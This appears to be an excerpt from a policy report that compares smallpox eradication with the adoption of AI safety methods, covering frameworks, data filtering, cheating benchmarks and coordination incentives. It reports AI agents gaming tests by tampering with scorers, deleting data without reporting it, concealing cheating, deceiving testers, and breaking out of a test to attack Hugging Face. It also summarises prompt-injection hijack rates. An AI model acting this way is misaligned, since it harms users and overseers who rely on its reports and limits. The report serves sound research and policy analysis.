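These six are also a biased sample, because governments usually attempted eradication where it already looked possible. Nobody has launched a worldwide campaign against tuberculosis or rabies, for example. The six therefore understate how much biology matters across all diseases. Even among the diseases people tried to eradicate, biology separates the successes from the failures better than money does.

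### How much was luck?

*Lessons and Benefits* judges that several national programmes narrowly succeeded, and that "fortuitous and unpredictable political developments" often decided the outcome. Success was uncertain even in the final months. The paper argues that any other eradication campaign would be unlikely to have fewer problems, and that a technically harder or less well supported one would probably fail.

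There is plenty of evidence that luck helped eradicate smallpox. The campaign was approved in 1966 by a margin of two votes, and its money nearly ran out in Ethiopia ten years later. It was also lucky that China had eliminated smallpox without WHO's help. Success in so many countries seems almost to require good luck. If each of the 31 endemic countries had an independent 80% chance of stopping transmission, the chance that all of them would do so was 0.8³¹, or about one in a thousand.

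That calculation gives each country only one attempt, but Bangladesh, for example, had to eliminate smallpox twice. If every country could try up to three times with the same odds, each would have a 99.2% chance of succeeding, and the chance for all 31 would rise to about 78%. The numbers are invented, and they assume that countries which finish early can stay free of smallpox while they wait for the others. But they show why a campaign can come close to failing many times without its overall success being a fluke. A setback against smallpox took time and money but did not make the next attempt harder, whereas delay against malaria gave resistance time to spread.

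Luck therefore probably affected the date of eradication more than whether it was possible. The date still mattered, because donors would not have paid for new attempts forever. HIV also limited the time available, though nobody knew this in 1977. It was already spreading in central Africa, and smallpox vaccine is dangerous to people whose immune systems HIV has damaged. In 1984 the US Army vaccinated a recruit who did not know he had HIV, and the vaccine virus spread across his body. If smallpox had survived into the late 1980s, vaccinators in Africa would have faced that risk with many of the people they were trying to protect.

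## How safety methods have spread among frontier AI developers

By December 2026 nearly every company that builds large language models used one safety method, training on human feedback. It spread quickly because it also made models more useful. Methods that mainly protect other people have spread less evenly, even where they are cheap and well understood.

### Training on human feedback

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but doesn't make it a good assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers correct this by having people choose the better answer from pairs the model has produced. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developer then trains the first model to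 give answers that the second scores highly.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, partly as safety research. They wanted to train systems for goals that nobody could write down exactly. For example, they used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI reported applying the method to its language model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the full-sized model, the extra training took less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's original training. OpenAI also paid about 40 contractors to write and compare answers.

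OpenAI used much the same approach for ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and its competitors in the US and China trained their assistants in similar ways. Nobody had to persuade them, because an assistant that follows instructions attracts customers.

The method made models safer, since developers could also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. But it rewards a model for pleasing people. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), reports that a chatbot trained to win users' approval can learn to pander to their opinions, and links this behaviour to mental health crises and suicides among users.

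### Filtering the training data

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge, and anyone who can retrain it may be able to undo the refusals. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it.

The Singapore Consensus cites a 2025 experiment by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, who removed text about biological threats from the data used in pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. The filtered model was over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than models given safeguards after pretraining. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation and did not visibly harm the model's other abilities. But the model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for example through a search tool.

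Filtering is harder for a company than it appears from these figures. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments with pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow, because a developer has to train a model to find out what a filter does. The filter also has to work in many languages, and it may remove laboratory methods that honest biologists need. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers share their filters for the worst material, such as instructions for biological weapons. Sharing would be easy, and no developer benefits from having such material in its data.

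OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had reused a filter built for an earlier model to remove weapons-related material from the training data of its gpt-oss models. Anthropic published a data-filtering experiment the same month. Many developers say little about their training data, so outsiders don't know how common such filtering is.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company based in Beijing, provided a clearer example in October 2026. It removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still far better at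 hacking than its predecessor.

The removal may also be easier to reverse than O'Brien's results suggest. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the model shares its predecessor's base and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot probably removed material from that later training, while O'Brien's experiment concerned pretraining.

Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that Moonshot acted amid growing fear that autonomous AI would speed up hacking. A company that publishes its model's weights has few other safeguards, since it can't monitor how people use their copies or recall the model. Moonshot's change reduced some of the model's measured ability, but not enough to make it uncompetitive. The decision did not oblige any other developer to do the same.

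### Published safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will require if a model has them. OpenAI's framework, for example, has "High" and "Critical" capability levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on its newest models, describes tests against these levels in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

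Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI from China, promised governments that they would publish one. By 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies that had done so.

Frameworks spread quickly partly because they take little work to write. Following one can be expensive if a company has to delay a model or restrict its use. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. A company that does this gives its competitors time to catch up.

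Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear triggers and firm promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But each company mostly plans for its own models, and the frameworks contain little about how companies would act together if a safeguard failed. Mengesha attributes this gap largely to free riding. Experiments on climate cooperation point to a further difficulty. When players did not know how much damage would trigger a catastrophe, they stopped contributing. They all preferred to prevent it, but each expected the others not to contribute.

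Anthropic's framework has also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous capability threshold without the required ones, on the reasoning that Anthropic's model would then add little to the risk. OpenAI added a similar provision in 2025. Such a clause makes sense for each company, because a developer that keeps expensive safeguards when a competitor has none loses business and may not make the world much safer. But if every framework had one, a single careless developer could lower the standard for all of them. Mengesha points out that the clause loosens a commitment without reducing the harm.

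The frameworks' results are also hard to compare. Cotra writes that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that a model may do well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on the test. Two companies could therefore both follow their frameworks and accept very different risks.

### Safeguards against sexual abuse imagery

Some AI models can generate sexual images of children or "nudify" photographs of real people. The Singapore Consensus describes the science of preventing this as comparatively mature. It says the main constraints are a lack of common standards, limited adoption and safeguards that people can easily remove.

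Developers can train a model to refuse requests for abuse images, scan its output, and label generated images so that websites can recognise them. They can also compare their training images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and delete any matches. Online services have used fingerprint matching since 2009, but in 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford University, found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images through the links in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image models. The organisation behind the dataset withdrew it and later issued a version without 2,236 of the suspect links.

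In April 2024 ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made child safety commitments that the charity Thorn had helped write. Elon Musk's company xAI was not among them. In January 2026 users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women and children in photographs. xAI restricted the feature after regulators in several countries began investigations and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Public pressure thus led xAI to adopt a safeguard that other companies had promised nearly two years earlier.

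Fingerprint matching costs little, but broader filtering can make a product worse. In November 2022 the British company Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data of its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0. Users complained that it drew people badly, and two weeks later the company released a version with a looser filter. Safeguards can also be hard to test, because many countries make it a crime to generate abuse images, even for testing. Britain announced in November 2025 that it would let approved testers do so.

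Open-weight models are the hardest case because users can retrain them or switch off the filters around them. According to Bengio and colleagues, such models have helped make convincing fake video widely available, and some commercial providers also lack effective safeguards. Known safeguards have still not reached every developer, even though hardly any legitimate company wants its product to make abuse images.

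### Preventable incidents and cheaper discoveries

Bengio and colleagues extend this finding beyond abuse images. They conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them and someone holds them to account. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. Ignorance of the methods is therefore unlikely to be the main problem at these companies.

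This conclusion is a judgement by experts, and some incidents would still happen even if every developer adopted the best methods available. The same document cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems.

Finding new safety methods may be getting easier. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open-weight models. Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

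People could already measure these failures, and the models were much weaker than the best ones, so the result doesn't show that AI agents could work out how to control a frontier model whose faults nobody has yet identified. But if a clearly defined fault can soon be fixed for little more than the price of the computing, failures will be due less to a shortage of ideas and more to developers' unwillingness to use them.

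### How often AI agents cheat

People outside a company can rarely see which safety methods it uses, but they can test how its models behave. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. One test covers reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats on a task instead of doing it properly, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. In another case, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

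Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. The scenarios covered 11 simulated work environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). A model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
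| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

There were too few scenarios for small differences to mean much. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may cheat only slightly more than GPT-6.2 Sol or only slightly less than Gemini 4 Neon. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

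The cheating rates of Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Anthropic's models also differ, though by less. Google may have improved its training between Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 4 models, or it may have taken less care with one model than with the others. In either case, a safety method has to spread within companies as well as between them.

Cheating rates are only indirect evidence of which methods a company has adopted. A low rate might result from a deliberate safety method, or from training tasks that happened to give the model fewer chances to benefit from cheating. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and may behave better then. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but four months later OpenAI released the model with the lowest cheating rate.

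Other tests have found cheating too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compared 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and found cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Its tasks differ from Gray Swan's, so the percentages are not comparable, but both tests found large differences between models.

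A model can do well on one kind of safety and badly on another. Gray Swan also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's newest models were among the most resistant. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had made less useful to hackers, was easy to hijack. At least one of 15 attacks on it succeeded 64.7% of the time, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the tests.

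Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it also sells private ones to AI developers. Its co-founder, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan keeps the test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. Kolter hopes the rankings will make companies compete on safety. Such competition would give developers a commercial reason to reduce cheating, much as customers' preferences gave them a reason to use human feedback.

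### How far open-weight models lag behind

Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. If a frontier company finds that its newest model can help with a dangerous task, people may be able to download a model with the same ability within a year. By then, other developers would need a safeguard that still works when the user has full control of the model.

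Many of closed companies' safeguards do not meet this condition. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor requests, block suspicious users and improve their filters after release, but someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the filters out. Developers can try to make a finished model "unlearn" a dangerous subject, but the best such methods have withstood only a few hundred steps of retraining. Filtering the pretraining data has a longer-lasting effect, but developers have to do it before they know exactly what the model will be able to do.

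Few developers check how dangerous an open-weight model becomes after someone deliberately retrains it for harm. This test is especially important because a company can't recall weights once people have copied them. Open-weight models also have benefits, since they let independent researchers study AI safety directly and they keep a few companies from controlling the technology.

### Who could spread the methods

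Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes advice on safety practices, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. These six companies included most of the leading American developers, but not xAI or any Chinese company. The Forum also cannot make its members adopt anything.

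Several governments have set up institutes to study and test advanced AI. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute tested OpenAI's models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, which ordinary users could not do. This kind of access depends on the developer's cooperation. The institute can tell a company about a weakness but cannot order the company to fix it.

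International bodies are weaker still. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of government institutes that runs joint tests, a new scientific panel at the United Nations and a Chinese proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. None of these bodies can require a company to use a particular safety method. The paper also describes a fragmented system, in which countries differ in their priorities and their ability to regulate AI.

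Private evaluators have begun to get closer access. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would receive access similar to an employee's and publish its findings. OpenAI is also expanding its work with evaluators. But Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports doubts about the science of these tests and the independence of the evaluators.

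Most of the money dedicated to AI safety methods goes to research. The Frontier Model Forum and several charities started the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million, and the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million. Both pay researchers to discover or test methods, but neither covers a developer's cost of adopting one, such as income lost by delaying a model.

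### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that go further than voluntary promises. California's law, SB 53, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the other two states' laws.

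| State | In force from | Main group covered | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York | January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
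| Illinois | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws make it harder for a large company to go without a framework or to abandon one quietly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the US and abroad. But the revenue threshold excludes smaller companies, even if their models are close to the frontier. A state would also struggle to enforce its law against a foreign developer with no staff or property in the US, although people in the US could still download the developer's models.

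The California and New York laws largely let developers choose their own safety methods. A company has to publish its framework, but neither state requires it to filter its training data or keep its agents' cheating below a certain rate. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer the law covers.

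## Which features of the smallpox campaign AI safety shares

Because there are so few legal requirements, the spread of a safety method still depends on what each developer gains from it and what its competitors do. The table compares frontier AI with smallpox on eight features that affected the eradication campaign, and on the number of parties that had to act.

| Feature | Smallpox | Frontier AI | Shared? |
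|---|---|---|---|
| The adopter protects itself | Governments protected their own people | Outsiders would bear most of the harm | Partly |
| The target stays fixed | The vaccine never stopped working | New models can outgrow a method | No |
| The task ends | Vaccination could stop | Every new model needs safeguards | No |
| The method is cheap and has an agreed test | Yes, once WHO had set up testing | Some methods are cheap, but there is no agreed test | Partly |
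| Failure is visible | Obvious rash | Some incidents are obvious, but hidden faults are not | Partly |
| Laggards lack means rather than will | Mostly | Mostly the reverse | No |
| A trusted body has access | Yes, by the end | Only where a developer invites it | Partly |
| Rivals share the aim | Yes | They also compete to lead | Partly |
| Number of parties | 31 endemic countries | About a dozen companies | Easier for AI |

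### Does one careless developer endanger everyone?

If one unsafe AI system could cause a worldwide disaster, safety is a weakest-link good, meaning that careful developers cannot make up for a careless one. Blomquist and colleagues use this reasoning to suggest basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever companies develop or deploy AI. They compare this with disease surveillance, which has to cover the whole world because an outbreak can start anywhere.

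However, Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to only part of AI safety. A breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) would be a best-shot good. Common standards for assessing safety would depend on many parties' combined efforts, as the limits on ozone-destroying gases did. They also warn that calling safety a global public good may dilute responsibility. The few companies and countries that build the most capable systems may find it easier to do too little if safety is treated as everyone's job.

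The concentration of capability also means that the least careful developer may not be the most dangerous one while its models lag behind. Suppose danger is capability multiplied by carelessness. If one developer's model scores 10 for capability and 0.3 for carelessness, and another's scores 2 and 0.9, the more careful developer is the bigger threat, at 3 against 1.8. But open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, and once the second developer's capability reaches 10, its danger rises to 9. The leaders therefore have some time to find and share a safety method before less careful developers catch up.

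Another objection is that safe systems could help defend against unsafe ones. For example, AI agents could find and fix security holes before a careless company's model exploited them. If one good defender can protect everyone, safety is closer to a best-shot good.

Anthropic uses both ideas in its safety policy. It warns that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which treats safety as a weakest-link good. It adds that responsible developers would then lose their ability to do safety research, which assumes that a careful company at the frontier can make everyone safer. That assumption may be true, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing it. Defence probably works better against hacking, where a software fix can reach millions of computers within days, than against an engineered disease, where a new vaccine would take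 months to make and distribute.

Partial adoption also helps more in AI safety than it did in smallpox eradication. If each of ten developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. If nine of them cut their own risk to 0.1%, the total falls to 1.9%, even if the tenth does nothing. By contrast, countries that had eliminated smallpox had to keep vaccinating while it persisted elsewhere. AI safety is therefore a weakest-link good in a looser sense than eradication, because the least careful of the capable developers limits how safe everyone can be, but the others' efforts still reduce the risk.

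### Ten developers and a public that pays for their mistakes

A developer might refuse a method even when its benefit to the world clearly exceeds its cost. Suppose ten developers can each adopt a method at a cost of 30. If all ten adopt it, they prevent a loss of 1,000, of which each developer would have borne 20 and the public 800. If even one refuses, the loss happens anyway. Even if the other nine adopt the method, the tenth would spend 30 to save itself 20.

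The table shows what a developer gains or loses by adopting the method rather than refusing it.

| | The other nine all adopt | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| No private benefit | 20 − 30 = −10 | −30 |
| Private benefit of 15 | 20 + 15 − 30 = 5 | 15 − 30 = −15 |

Universal adoption would cost 300 and save 1,000. But without a private benefit, each developer would pay 30 to save itself 20, so it would refuse even if it were certain that the rest would adopt. This is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the parties gain if they all cooperate. If all ten developers adopted, each would be 10 worse off. They would have no reason to make an agreement even if they trusted one another completely, because most of the benefit would go to people outside it.

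Governments were in a different position with smallpox because they were responsible for the victims. If ten governments owned these developers and each was responsible for a tenth of the public, each would weigh a saving of 20 + 80 = 100 against a cost of 30. Each would gain 70, as in the earlier example of ten countries helping to complete eradication. Real governments often neglected such gains, but a company has much less reason to consider them.

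Now suppose adopting the method also brings a developer a private benefit of 15, from customers who prefer safer products or from lower legal liability. The developer now gains 5 by adopting if the other nine do, but still does better to refuse if any of them refuses, so the decision becomes a coordination game. The developer should adopt if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that all nine others will. If their decisions are independent, each must be about 97% likely to adopt for the chance to be that high. Only a private benefit above 30 would make adoption worthwhile whatever the others did.

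The public could also pay the developers. Slightly more than 10 each, or about 100 in total, would be enough if they trusted one another. Slightly more than 30 each would be enough even without trust, and would still leave the public almost 500 better off. Liability could have the same effect without a subsidy, since a developer that expected to owe the public 800 would spend 30 to avoid it. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability is weaker for a small developer or a very large disaster.

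These results assume that one refusal causes the whole loss. If each adopter instead averted a tenth of the loss by itself, the public would benefit from every adoption, and the last developer would matter less. But every developer would also have less reason to adopt. Adopting would save it only 2, so it would need a private benefit of more than 28 to make adopting worthwhile.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

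Private benefits do sometimes seem large enough. OpenAI had planned to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which covered staying within its authorised task and reporting what it had done.

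Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI's decision came a day before DevDay, its event for software developers, and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic. But releasing the model could also have lost OpenAI customers, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says worries about safety and risk have become a leading obstacle to the use of AI, especially agents. A developer with a reputation for reliable models could therefore win customers.

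Employees are another source of pressure. OpenAI had already paused some work on its models in August, after several people who had led its safety work left the company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, the head of an AI safety nonprofit, who argued that more researchers would have left without the pause.

The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence that self-interest will be enough in general. The model's faults would have annoyed customers, and a fault that harmed only outsiders would give a company less reason to hold a model back. GPT-6 Astra remained available even though Britain's AI Security Institute reported, also on 28 September, that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In some of these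 simulations, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. OpenAI's delay was also short, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The company made the decision itself and could have decided differently. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. Jackson praises the decision but calls it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company to make such decisions. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI were behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and Jackson argues this gave them huge incentives to ignore safety concerns and release their latest models.

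Anthropic has been open about how competition affects its safety commitments. The new version of its safety policy, announced in February (Anthropic, 2026), divides its measures into two groups. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company will keep certain protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do, including filters on requests and controls on access. It had promised to take some other measures alone, but now only recommends them to the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reports. In terms of the example, the company thinks the first group is worth taking on its own and the second is worthwhile only if others take them too.

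Companies and their employees have also asked for a way to act together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI's leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports on a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this becomes necessary. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

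In a September letter, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws went further and called on all frontier developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Such an agreement can work if each company would gain from a slowdown that included everyone. The endorsements suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they would gain, but a company gives up almost nothing by endorsing a statement.

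### A moving target and a task without an end

The smallpox vaccine never stopped working, but AI safety methods can become outdated within a few years. OpenAI wrote most of its original framework for dangerous capabilities in December 2023. By August 2026 the company considered it obsolete for systems that could hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

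In this respect AI safety looks more like the campaign against malaria, which depended on killing mosquitoes before they became resistant to DDT. But AI developers can choose when to train a more capable model, whereas nobody could slow the evolution of mosquitoes. Pacing AI development would give safety researchers time to catch up, although a pause by one company would not stop other companies' models from improving.

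A safety method can also change how fast companies move. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races in which spending on safety can increase overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The danger is greatest when the competitors are closely matched.

Eradication also saved money permanently, because countries could stop vaccinating. AI safety has no final saving to justify a large effort now, because a developer has to test and monitor each new model for as long as it keeps making them. The nearest smallpox equivalent is the rich countries before 1977, which went on paying to keep the disease out. Political support for AI safety therefore has to last much longer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a 2023 US order that made companies building powerful AI share safety information with the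 government. The order lapsed after a change of president.

The three legislators want developers to work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. Using this as a stopping point would require a way to compare the two, and nobody has agreed on one.

### Tests and symptoms

Some AI safety methods are cheap, as smallpox vaccination was, and add only a percent or two to the cost of computing. Delay costs much more. In August, for example, OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run without saying when it would resume.

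A bigger difference is that AI safety has no agreed test. The AI Security Institute noted that GPT-6 Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so its test results may not show how it would act elsewhere. Formal verification would avoid this problem, but Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues judge existing methods inadequate for language models and complex agents (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). Freedman told Axios that the fate of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was for a company to verify its own models.

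Smallpox vaccine also went largely unchecked until WHO set up common testing, which took only a few years. Common testing for AI may take longer to set up because AI models, unlike vaccine, can behave differently when they are tested.

Some failures of AI systems are easy to see. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Axios reported in August that every major AI company had disclosed recent cyber incidents. But a company usually learns of a failure before anyone else and may have reasons to keep quiet about it, just as some Indian clinics kept quiet about smallpox. Jackson writes that when OpenAI's agents gained access to medical data held by the Australian government, the company seems not to have told officials for weeks. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss anything journalists don't hear about.

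Hidden faults are more worrying, because a model that deceives its testers may show nothing unusual until it does serious harm. Polio is a better comparison than smallpox for these faults, because health workers have to track it through sewage. Researchers can likewise look for warning signs inside a model, but they do not yet have a method reliable enough to prove that there are none.

### Laggards that know what to do

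Most countries that were slow to eliminate smallpox lacked resources, so WHO could help them with manuals, consultants and small sums for petrol. The largest AI developers have money and expert staff and already know the safety methods, so the same help would change little.

Smaller developers are a partial exception. A company that publishes open-weight models may not have the staff or computing power to test what happens when someone retrains a model to cause harm. Shared tests and free expert help could help such companies a lot, as WHO's seed virus helped vaccine producers. The closest precedent for a rich company that does not want to pay for safety is a government such as Ethiopia's, for which smallpox was a low priority. Foreign donors paid for much of Ethiopia's programme, but the public might reasonably prefer to require a wealthy company to pay for safety itself.

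### Who may inspect

WHO's certification commissions could go anywhere and talk to anyone. Some AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators examine their models and internal work, but the developers decide who gets access and how much to show them.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international security arrangements and concluded that any AI agreement would probably need strong powers of verification. The START treaties between the US and the Soviet Union (later Russia) limited long-range nuclear weapons and allowed inspections. The first let each side visit at short notice and keep inspectors at certain sites around the clock. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet programme that included smallpox went undetected under it.

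Inspection has its own limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites but has to leave punishment to the UN Security Council. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before the agency's inspectors found it. Governments can also withdraw access, as Russia did when it stopped American inspections in 2022. The US rejected one proposal for verifying the biological weapons treaty because it might reveal trade secrets, much as the Lister Institute had refused to let WHO's experts see its vaccine production.

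Wasil and colleagues note that international agencies often give members something in return for inspection, such as help with the peaceful use of nuclear energy or chemistry. Governments that admitted WHO's commissions gained a verdict their neighbours would believe. AI developers would have a similar reason to admit inspectors if customers or insurers insisted on an independent check.

### Where rival countries could cooperate

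The US and the Soviet Union both wanted to eradicate smallpox, and neither lost a military or commercial advantage by giving vaccine away. The US and China also share an interest in avoiding an AI disaster, but each wants to lead in the technology. Zeng and colleagues complain that some countries treat AI as a strategic resource and use export controls and technological blockades to put their own security first.

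Safety research can make AI more capable, which is a problem when rivals share it. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". A better understanding of how a model works, for example, may help both the people overseeing it and those trying to make it more powerful. Training on human feedback is another example. Sharing smallpox vaccine did not strengthen a rival in this way.

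Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers for a country that cooperates with a rival on AI safety. The work might advance AI capabilities generally, help the rival more than the country itself, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm.

| Area | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware or security |
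| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | Countries shape the rules to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers for safety research | A rival uses them to build more dangerous systems |
| Evaluations | Testing what a model knows about weapons | The tests reveal national security information |

They consider verification and protocols the easier areas. Verification usually means checking a claim that a country has already made, so inspectors need to learn little that is new. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. A rival might build a secret flaw into a verification system, but the developers could publish its code and reward anyone who found a flaw. Protocols mostly record what all sides already know.

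WHO's smallpox campaign included both a protocol, its vaccine manual, and verification, by commissions that checked governments' claims. This supports Bucknall and colleagues' ranking a little, but they considered only the risks of each area, not its benefits. A protocol may be easy to agree on because it requires very little.

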